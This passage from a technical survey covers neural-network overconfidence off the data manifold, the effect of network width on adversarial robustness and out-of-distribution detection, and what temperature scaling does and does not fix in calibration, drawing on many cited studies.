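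Later tests also cast doubt on how well ACET resists attacks on unfamiliar images. A network that has learned to give equally low confidence throughout a region has almost no gradient there, so an attack that follows the gradient can get stuck even if an image with high confidence is close by. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 with a collection of real images in place of noise and attacked it from many starting points with several methods. Before the attack, the network gave CIFAR-10 images higher confidence than house numbers 99.3% of the time. Changing each colour value in the house numbers by at most 0.01 reduced this to 4.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported 88% for a similar test with weaker attacks. The attacks may not explain the whole difference, because the two ACET networks were not identical and Meinke and colleagues found that training sometimes produced almost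 no robustness.

### Scaling after the remedy

ACET trains only on valid pixel values and does not change the architecture, so the theorem still applies. Repeating the scaling test on the ACET networks gave these results:

| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
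| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Hein and colleagues conclude that ACET also influences the network far from the data, because the factors are much larger than with plain training. The factors are much larger on three of the four datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the median is 9.9 with both plain training and ACET.

The 0.0% for MNIST in the second column is weak evidence about other images. A factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ turns practically every pixel of a noise image white once the values are clipped to the valid range, so at least half of the MNIST trials tested the same white square. CIFAR-100 provides a better comparison. ACET left the median factor there unchanged, so it had no measurable effect on how soon the network became overconfident along the ray, but it reduced the share of overconfident predictions on valid images of this kind from 99.8% to zero.

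### Other activation functions

The theorem depends on how the activation function behaves for very large inputs. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proved that along any ray, ReLU networks approach a linear function and networks with the S-shaped tanh activation approach a constant. According to the paper, the ReLU proof also applies to activation functions that approach ReLU for large inputs, such as Swish.

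Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results hold for the GELU. An argument by Ziyin and colleagues suggests that the result for single networks does hold, because the difference between GELU and ReLU vanishes for inputs far from zero in either direction. Far along a ray, each unit in every layer grows almost linearly, fades to zero or stays constant. The logits of a plain feedforward GELU network therefore approach straight lines, and if one class's logit has the largest slope, that class's probability tends to 1.

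Measurements in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) agree with this. The paper trained GELU networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the function x² between −3 and 3. Although a single GELU is flat on one side, the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions, because the networks contained units facing each way. Rocha and colleagues point out that softmax outputs cannot grow without limit. The logits behind them can, however, and softmax turns a growing gap between logits into a confidence that approaches 1.

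The theorem doesn't apply to tanh and sigmoid networks because their units saturate. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that, with a single input, their outputs approach constants exponentially fast. The confidence then levels off below 1, but it can still be high. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits gives 99.9% confidence.

### Normalisation and transformers

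Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, has a similar effect. It subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides the results by their standard deviation. If all the values become a hundred times larger, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. Far along a ray, the normalised values approach fixed numbers, and so do the logits, provided that no skip connection bypasses the normalisation. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, does not have this effect. After training, it multiplies and shifts each value by stored constants, so the network remains piecewise affine.

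*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. It proves that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the average output, over random starting weights, within a fixed limit for all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to unlimited outputs. In the paper's experiments with networks of two 128-unit layers, outputs outside the training range levelled off with layer normalisation and continued in a straight line without it. The guarantee depends on how the network was trained. The paper also shows that networks with layer normalisation can fit the data equally well and have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. A limit on the outputs does not imply low confidence either, as the tanh case shows.

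The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover most transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine and layer normalisation just before the output layer limits the size of the logits. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers do not show the usual rise in confidence as an input moves away from the decision boundary. They can still be overconfident. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to standard attention, which barely preserves distances between inputs when the inputs are unbounded.

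### Unfamiliar inputs that are not scaled

Confidence often falls on realistic unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight image and text datasets, with changes such as added noise, rotation, or drawings in place of photographs. As the inputs differed more from the training data, the predictions moved closer to the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. For ten equally common digits, that is a probability of 0.1 each.

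They traced this to the later layers. Training images produce signals that line up with the directions in which a layer's weights are large. Signals from unfamiliar images line up less well, so they weaken from layer to layer until the output is largely determined by the biases, which are close to the best constant guess.

This does not contradict the theorem, because scaling an image strengthens its signal. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of length 1 or less, which excludes scaling without limit. Scaling also makes the biases irrelevant, whereas the biases dominate in their experiments.

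The plain networks of Hein and colleagues partly follow this pattern. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and between 0.738 and 0.825 on noise and unrelated photographs. Its confidence fell but stayed far above the 0.1 of a constant guess. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, so an attacker can avoid the drop in confidence even within the valid pixel range.

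## Widening a network: effects on robustness and on off-manifold predictions

To isolate the effect of width, several studies since 2020 have varied it while keeping the rest of the network and its training the same, mostly in image classifiers. The results are hard to interpret because widening a layer always adds parameters, which help the network fit its training data, and may also make the network wider than its input dimension, which matters for the connectedness theorem.

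### The width that just fits the training set

As a network becomes wider, its error on test images sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is clearest when some of the training labels are wrong. The peak lies near the fitting threshold, the width at which the network can only just reproduce its training labels.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) examined how decision regions change around this threshold. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network had k filters in the first layer and proportionally more in later layers, with k ranging from 1 to the standard 64. They trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data, once with correct labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones.

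To draw the regions, they picked three training images at random. Three points determine a plane, and every point in this plane is a weighted mixture of the three images. The researchers coloured a patch of the plane around the images according to the network's labels and calculated two scores:

- The fragmentation score is the number of separate single-label areas in the patch, averaged over 1,000 sets of three images.
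- The reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label identically, averaged over 500 sets. The two networks differ only in their random starting weights.

With 20% wrong labels, the test error dipped at k = 4, peaked at k = 10, then fell steadily. Fragmentation also peaked near k = 10, where the patch broke up into many small areas. Two training runs also agreed much less there than at other widths. By k = 20 the areas were larger and smoother again. With correct labels, the test error had no such peak, but fragmentation still had a small one near k = 7.

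These peaks do not occur where the network's width matches the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the first layer produces 1,024 values per filter, so the network is narrow up to k = 3 and wide from k = 4. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the number grows roughly with the square of k, so there are about 25,000 at k = 3 and 270,000 at k = 10. With 50,000 training images, the narrow versions are also under-parameterised, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of narrowness from that of having too few parameters. It does show that the worst fragmentation can occur in a network that is wider than its input and has about five parameters per training image.

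Like the region counts along straight lines, the fragmentation score can count areas as separate that join elsewhere in the full space.

Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far an image can move in a random direction before its label changes. From k = 10 upwards, this distance grew with width, even around the mislabelled training images. Wide networks therefore fitted the wrong labels by placing the mislabelled images inside larger regions, and still made fewer errors on test images. The researchers conclude that the peak in test error comes mainly from unnecessary changes of label between training points. However, distances in random directions are weak evidence of how well a network resists deliberate attacks.

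### Predictions on unfamiliar images

The same researchers drew planes through three images of random pixels, or three photographs with shuffled pixels. The regions in these planes were almost uniform. One architecture, DenseNet, labelled nearly all the random images "bird", while a vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile".

They offer a theorem as an explanation. Suppose that a network's output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√d per unit of distance, where d is the number of pixel values. For an image of random pixels, the output is then within t of its median with probability at least

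1 − L · exp(−2πdt²/L²) / (πt√d)

For CIFAR-10 images, with L = 10 and t = 0.1, this is about 92%. But networks that are easy to fool are much steeper. If an adversarial change of length 0.5 can move the output from 0 to 1, L must be at least 111, and the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't show whether the median output is confident.

In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) tested how width affects the detection of unfamiliar images. They varied the width parameter from 1 to 128 in a plain convolutional network, ResNet-18, and the transformers ViT and Swin. They kept the depth constant, gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained each network five times. Every detection method that uses the logits showed double descent, with its worst results near the fitting threshold.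 Some methods that use only the network's internal representation did not show double descent.

The table compares the best width below the threshold with the largest width, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the probability, in per cent, that a CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a CIFAR-100 image, so 50 is chance. The softmax score is the network's confidence. The other score, NECO, measures how much of an image's internal representation lies in the directions that the training images occupy.

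| Network | Softmax score, small | Softmax score, widest | NECO, small | NECO, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 74.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Swin | 61.9 | 65.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| ViT | 65.2 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 67.4 |

Widening helped ResNet-18 and Swin. The CNN became slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and much worse when the unfamiliar images were landscapes and interiors and were scored by their largest logit, with its result falling from 73.0 to 60.1. Ben Ammar and colleagues link these differences to how tightly each class's images cluster in the last hidden layer. Widening loosened the clusters in the CNN and tightened them in the other three networks. This explanation fits most of the results but not the ViT's softmax score, and four architectures are too few to establish a rule. The figures also measure only how well a network ranks familiar images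 above unfamiliar ones. A network could give every unfamiliar image a confidence of 0.98 and still score 100 if its confidence on familiar images were always higher.

They also prove that a peak must occur in a simple case, a classifier that fits p weights to n noisy examples by least squares. When p is almost equal to n, there is little choice of weights, and reproducing the noise can require very large ones. When p is much larger than n, many solutions exist, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. The error due to noise is proportional to p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n and to n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n. For 1,000 examples, this factor is 1 with 500 weights, 110 with 990, 10 with 1,100 and 0.1 with 10,000. The theorem applies these factors to the gap between the classifier and an ideal one that is undecided on unfamiliar inputs.

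The peak may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that theory no longer predicts double descent if training stops early, and that studies of increasingly large language models and vision transformers generally do not find it. The experiments above used wrong labels and very long training, which make the peak easier to see.

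### The law of robustness

A network with as many parameters as training examples can often fit them, but perhaps only with a function that changes very steeply between them. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a lower limit on the steepness. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of distance. A function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

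√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. To keep the constant near 1, a network therefore needs about nd parameters instead of n. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on nearly all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
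- The labels contain noise, and the function's average squared error on the training set is below the noise level, so it has fitted some of the noise.

The main idea of the proof is to count functions. It starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and inputs labeled 1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, the function is almost constant on most inputs, so it equals 1 or −1 (whichever is rarer) with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The probability that it fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a family of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times this bound. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like one with exp(p) functions, so a good fit is likely only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

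MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. If the images satisfied the theorem's assumptions, a network with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28, ignoring the other factors. The theorem scales inputs to a typical length of about 1, so at a slope of 28 the output could go from −1 to 1 within a distance of 0.07. The lower bound falls to about 9 with 600,000 parameters, 2.8 with 6 million, and 1 with 47 million.

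About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at each training point, positive or negative to match the point's label, much like the radial basis function networks in the previous section. Storing the location and label of every point takes n(d + 1) numbers. Random points in many dimensions are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap at the training points.

For real images, the predicted number of parameters depends on which dimension is used. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative. They assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. Experiments by Madry and colleagues had found that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed, far more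 than robustly trained networks had at the time. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's intrinsic dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, a size such networks had already reached.

The law concerns the number of parameters and the steepness of the output, so it does not replace the connectedness theorem. A network with 77 hidden layers of 784 leaky ReLUs has more than 47 million parameters, enough to meet the law's minimum for MNIST, but with full-rank weights its class regions are still connected. The connectedness theorem does not apply to a network with one hidden layer of 785 units, but that network has only about 617,000 parameters, which is below the minimum. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee a smooth network either, because the law only rules out smooth fits by smaller ones.

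*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and obtains the weaker limit √(n/p). On some kinds of data, a number of parameters proportional to n may therefore be enough for robustness. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have since extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, since multiplying all the logits by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)) for a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in its family. Stable classification therefore also needs about nd parameters, where d may be the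 intrinsic dimension. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both the average distance and test accuracy increased with network width.

### How much width protects the training points?

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove a theorem about width itself in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*. They consider N training points, with points of different classes at least a distance δ apart, and ask when a ReLU network can correctly label everything within a radius σ of each point. The radius has to be less than δ/2, or the balls around points of different classes could overlap.

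A network with at least d + 6 units per layer can achieve any such radius if it is deep enough. For a smaller width k, the largest radius achievable for every dataset shrinks as N^(−2/k), apart from dimension-dependent factors and slight differences in the exponent. The width must therefore grow with log N to keep the radius from shrinking as the dataset grows.

The constants leave a wide gap between what is proved possible and what is proved impossible. For 60,000 MNIST-sized images, the theorem guarantees a radius of about 7% of δ at width 784 and 3% at width 200. For this many images, the impossibility result excludes nothing unless the network is only one or two units wide. So narrow networks can protect a small ball around every training image, although nobody has shown that ordinary training finds such weights. This is compatible with the connectedness theorem, because a path can join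 two protected balls of the same class while avoiding the balls of other classes.

### Stability and accuracy under attack

In practice, adversarial training had seemed to work best with wide networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 1, 5 and 10 times its basic width. Their training loss has two parts:

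loss on the original image + λ · largest increase in loss under attack

In their main experiments they used TRADES, which replaces the second part with a measure of how much the network's predictions change. A larger λ puts more weight on resisting attacks. They then attacked the test images by changing each colour value by up to 8 grey levels and measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label does not change, whether or not it was correct. Robust accuracy is the share whose predicted label is correct and does not change.

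| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 6: accuracy without attack | 76.3% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| λ = 6: perturbation stability | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| λ = 6: robust accuracy | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Best λ | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Best λ: accuracy without attack | 73.8% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Best λ: perturbation stability | 71.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Best λ: robust accuracy | 48.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

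With the same λ, wider networks were less stable. Some loss of stability is expected as accuracy rises, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. When each of the three networks used its best λ, they were equally stable and the wider ones were more accurate, so λ should be retuned after a network is widened. Wu and colleagues automate this by adjusting λ during training to keep the ratio between the two parts of the loss the same as in a well-tuned small network.

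None of the networks they compare is narrow in the sense of the connectedness theorem. Even the narrowest has a first layer that produces 16,384 values, more than five times the number in the image.

They explain the loss of stability with a theorem about lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their random starting values. The theorem limits the slope of the loss to at most a multiple of the square root of the width. A rising upper limit does not prove that the slope itself rises, but they also measured steeper slopes in wider networks during adversarial training.

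Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) obtained a different limit in *Robustness in deep learning*. They study how much a small random change to an input alters the output on average, which they also call perturbation stability, although here a larger value is worse. For a common choice of starting weights, their upper limit for a lazily trained network with L layers of width m and o outputs is proportional to

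√(L³m/o) · exp(−m/L³) + 1

As the network widens, the limit first grows because of the square root, then settles at a constant as the exponential dominates. On MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10, the measured sensitivity also rose at first, then fell.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as width harming robustness in under-parameterised networks and improving it in over-parameterised ones. But taken literally, their formula peaks at a width of m = L³/2, which depends only on the depth and not on the number of training examples. For two layers, the peak is at a width of 4, narrower than any network they tested. The measured curve for two layers also rose at first, so the theory captures the curve's shape but not the position of its peak. When the weights of a two-layer network moved far from their starting values, sensitivity was lower and fell steadily with width,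 as another of their theorems predicts for early training.

The networks range in width from far below MNIST's input dimension to far above it, a range few other studies cover. But their average sensitivity to random changes doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that whether widening improves robustness depends on which errors one counts. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers all attacks that change the predicted label, and separately those that do so without changing the true label, which it calls consistent. As the number of features grew from 1,000 to 16,000 in an artificial classification problem, the usual robust error rose while the error under consistent attacks fell. The same happened when a neural network replaced the linear classifier. The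 improvement came from better accuracy on unaltered inputs. A standard robustness test can therefore penalise a larger model for changing its prediction when the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with altered digits.

The length of training also affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) analyses extremely wide, lazily trained networks that predict a number from noisy examples. If training stops early, their error under attack shrinks with more data as fast as any method could achieve. If they fit every example exactly with the smallest possible weights, by a suitable measure, the error under attack grows without limit. Bubeck and Sellke had already suggested early stopping as a way to avoid their law, which applies only to networks that fit the noise.

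Larger models are more robust in some comparisons. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for ResNet-50 to below 15% for DINOv2-G, a very large vision transformer. But these figures average over random changes, masks, added objects and ordinary image corruptions, not attacks computed from the network's own gradients. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the trend cannot be attributed to width. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in their input, and finds that adding capacity reduced error under attack more than regularisation, data augmentation or adversarial training did, when each method could raise error on unattacked inputs by at most 50%.

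Other comparisons show no steady benefit from larger networks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which score written answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserting misleading sentences worked better the larger the model was. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), an adversarially trained image classifier one third the size of the previous best beat it by 1 percentage point with the same amount of computation. The earlier network had been too large for the amount of computation used to train it.

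Where the extra units are added may also matter. *NERO-Net* (2026) cites earlier work in which making the last stage of a residual network narrower and shallower improved robustness. It also warns that most such studies use adversarial training, which makes the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. The table lists the measured effects of greater width or size.

| Study | What changed | Outcome measured | Direction of effect |
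|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | Width of ResNet-18 | Fragmentation in planes between images | Worse up to the fitting threshold, then better |
| Somepalli and colleagues | Width of ResNet-18 | Agreement between training runs | Lowest near the threshold, high on either side |
| Ben Ammar and colleagues | Width of four architectures | Detection of unfamiliar images | Worst near the threshold; widest better for ResNet-18 and Swin, worse for CNN, mixed for ViT |
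| Wu and colleagues | Width, same λ | Labels unchanged by attack | Worse |
| Wu and colleagues | Width, best λ for each | Correct labels under attack | Better |
| Zhu and colleagues | Width, lazy training | Average sensitivity to random changes | Worse, then better |
| Zhu and colleagues | Width, two layers, non-lazy training | Average sensitivity to random changes | Better |
| von Berg and colleagues | Width | Average distance to the boundary | Better |
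| *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks* | Number of features | Error under all attacks | Worse |
| *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks* | Number of features | Error under consistent attacks | Better |
| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data* | Parameters, across existing models | Errors on altered and corrupted images | Better |
| *Bigger Is Safer* | Model capacity | Error under attack | Better |
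| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* | Parameters of reward models | Success of text attacks | No steady trend |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | Model size, same computation | Correct labels under attack | Smaller model slightly better |

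## Temperature scaling: what calibration repairs and what it leaves

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with much less computation than changing a network's width, which requires retraining. It rescales the trained network's logits so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. This works well for inputs like those in the test set. However, the usual measure of calibration does not include predictions away from the training data, so a network can do well on that measure and still be overconfident there.

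### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar ones into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

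ECE = sum over bins m of (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. An invented example with 100 test images shows the calculation:

| Range of confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 12 (60%) | 5% |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15% |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 45 (90%) | 8% |

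The ECE is 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.5 × 8% = 9.5%. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that a calibration error does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and shows how to split the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part when there are two classes. In this example, the overconfident part would be 8.5% and the underconfident part 1%.

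The choice of bins also affects the result. Wide bins can hide gaps that cancel out, while bins with few images can show gaps due to chance. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). It needs no bins, and it depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

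A low ECE alone does not make a classifier useful. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated but right only 10% of the time.

Inputs missing from the test set do not affect the ECE, and rare ones barely affect it. If one test input in 10,000 were static that the network labelled with complete confidence, the ECE would change by about 0.01 percentage points at most.

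### One number for all logits

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made temperature scaling the standard way to calibrate a neural network. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. After training, the developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 4 on every held-out example. Its confidence is then 98%, but it is right only 73% of the time. The best temperature is 4, because dividing the logits by 4 reduces the gap to 1, which gives a confidence of 73%.

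Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label. If zₖ is larger than zⱼ, then zₖ/T is larger than zⱼ/T for any positive T, so the class with the largest logit stays the same. This is true for every input, so the decision regions don't change. Inputs along a path that shared a label before scaling still share it, and an adversarial example that the network misclassified is still misclassified.

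Dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T. The scaled network has the same widths and ranks as the original, so the connectedness theorem and its extension to confidence still apply if they applied before scaling.

More flexible corrections multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this kind that never changes the predicted label. The extra flexibility can also worsen calibration. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% with temperature scaling, but matrix scaling raised it to 25.49% because its many parameters overfitted the small held-out set.

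### The two-unit network at different temperatures

The table shows the confidence of the two-unit network from the worked example at three temperatures.

| Input | Label | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), centre of the red data | red | 98% | 73% | 51% |
| (2, 0), edge of the blue data | blue | over 99.9999% | 97% | 53.5% |
| (0, 20), far from all data | blue | almost 100% | 99.995% | just under 60% |
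| (0, 1000), further still | blue | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With T = 4, the network is much less sure of the red centre but still almost certain that (0, 20) is blue, because the blue logit there only falls from 40 to 10. The temperature has to be about 99 before confidence at (0, 20) drops below 60%. At that temperature, the network is almost undecided on its own training data, but its scaled blue logit at (0, 1000) is still 40.

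Fitting T to this network's data would not produce either temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a classifier makes no errors on the held-out examples, lowering T always reduces the cross-entropy, so the best temperature is zero. The two-unit network labels all three rectangles correctly, so its 98% confidence at the red centre counts as underconfidence. As T approaches zero, the network becomes perfectly calibrated on its data, and its confidence approaches 100% at every input not exactly on the boundary. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1, since a held-out set without errors may be too small. With that limit, T would stay at 1 and the two-unit network would not change.

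A more complex correction of the logits would not help either. At (0, 13.5), in the empty space where the two blue parts join, the logits are 14 for blue and 0 for red, the same as at the blue example (2, 0). Any method that uses only the logits must give both points the same confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues built images that look like one photograph but have the logits of another, and such a method must give each image the same confidence as the photograph whose logits it shares. Hein and colleagues likewise conclude that processing the softmax outputs cannot prevent confident predictions far from the data.

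With two classes, temperature scaling also never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it cannot make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect from their confidence. With three or more classes, the order can change. Logits of 2, 0 and −18 give a confidence of 88%, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 91%. At T = 4, these become 62% and 51%. Scaling can therefore make a confidence threshold somewhat better or worse at detecting unfamiliar images, but T is fitted to familiar images without regard to this effect.

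### Wider networks and overconfidence

Guo and colleagues found that wider networks were worse calibrated, which suggests that narrowness is not the main cause of overconfidence. They trained 14-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of filters per layer. Wider networks could make fewer errors, but their ECE was substantially higher. Increasing the depth had the same effect.

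They explain this by what happens late in training. Once a network labels almost every training image correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become more confident than a smaller one. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse, so the network was choosing labels more accurately even as its probabilities got worse. Increasing the penalty on large weights continued to improve calibration past the point where accuracy was best. They do not claim to have proved that size causes overconfidence.

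A classifier can be overconfident without excess capacity. Bai, Mei and colleagues prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, is overconfident even when it has the right form for the data and far more examples than parameters. They also construct a different activation function and loss that make a classifier underconfident at some probabilities.

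Guo and colleagues tested calibration on ordinary test images, so their experiment does not show how width affects confidence off the data manifold. It probably contains no narrow networks either, since four filters make the first layer wider than a CIFAR image. The same limitation applies to a much larger collection in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), which includes 32,768 networks that differ only in their number of channels per layer, with a minimum of eight. Calibration and connectedness are also separate properties. The two-unit network is narrow and joins the two parts of blue, yet it is underconfident on its own data.

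### Newer architectures

The link between size and overconfidence has weakened since 2017. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Among the best calibrated were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses neither convolutions nor attention. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated on corrupted ones. Differences between families remained after temperature scaling, and neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data could explain them. For one residual network, the ECE after scaling was 1.85% with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images.

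Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

Correcting underconfidence requires a T below 1, which raises the network's confidence on every input where the logits are not all equal. Calibrating an underconfident network therefore also makes it more confident about static and adversarial examples. A developer who applies temperature scaling as a general precaution against overconfidence may increase it instead.

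The cause of the underconfidence is unclear. Hekler and colleagues suggest architecture, pretraining and regularisation as possible causes but did not test them separately. When they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, the networks' calibration error rose as the images became more corrupted, as it does in older networks. They take this as a sign that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from training rather than architecture.

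### Data that change after calibration

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the distributions differ. They fitted T on unaltered images, then measured the ECE under 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. To test ad-click prediction, they replaced some of the input categories at random. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across all altered versions of each dataset.

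| Data | Median, unscaled | Median, scaled | Upper quartile, unscaled | Upper quartile, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 4.9% | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% | 12.9% |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 14.9% |

Scaling still helped on the distorted images, but it left large calibration errors under the worst distortions. On CIFAR-10 it removed about 60% of the median error but less than 40% of the upper-quartile error. On the advertisement data it made calibration worse. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better on the images. To test whether this was only because several networks have more parameters than one, the researchers doubled the number of filters in single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion.

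They also gave digit classifiers images of letters. Most of the methods they compared produced confident predictions for these images, even when the classifiers were well calibrated on digits.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in practice, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used natural ones, such as X-rays from different scanners and tissue samples with different staining. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, calibration improved most when they fitted it on the ordinary held-out images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. Plain temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a method designed for changing data.

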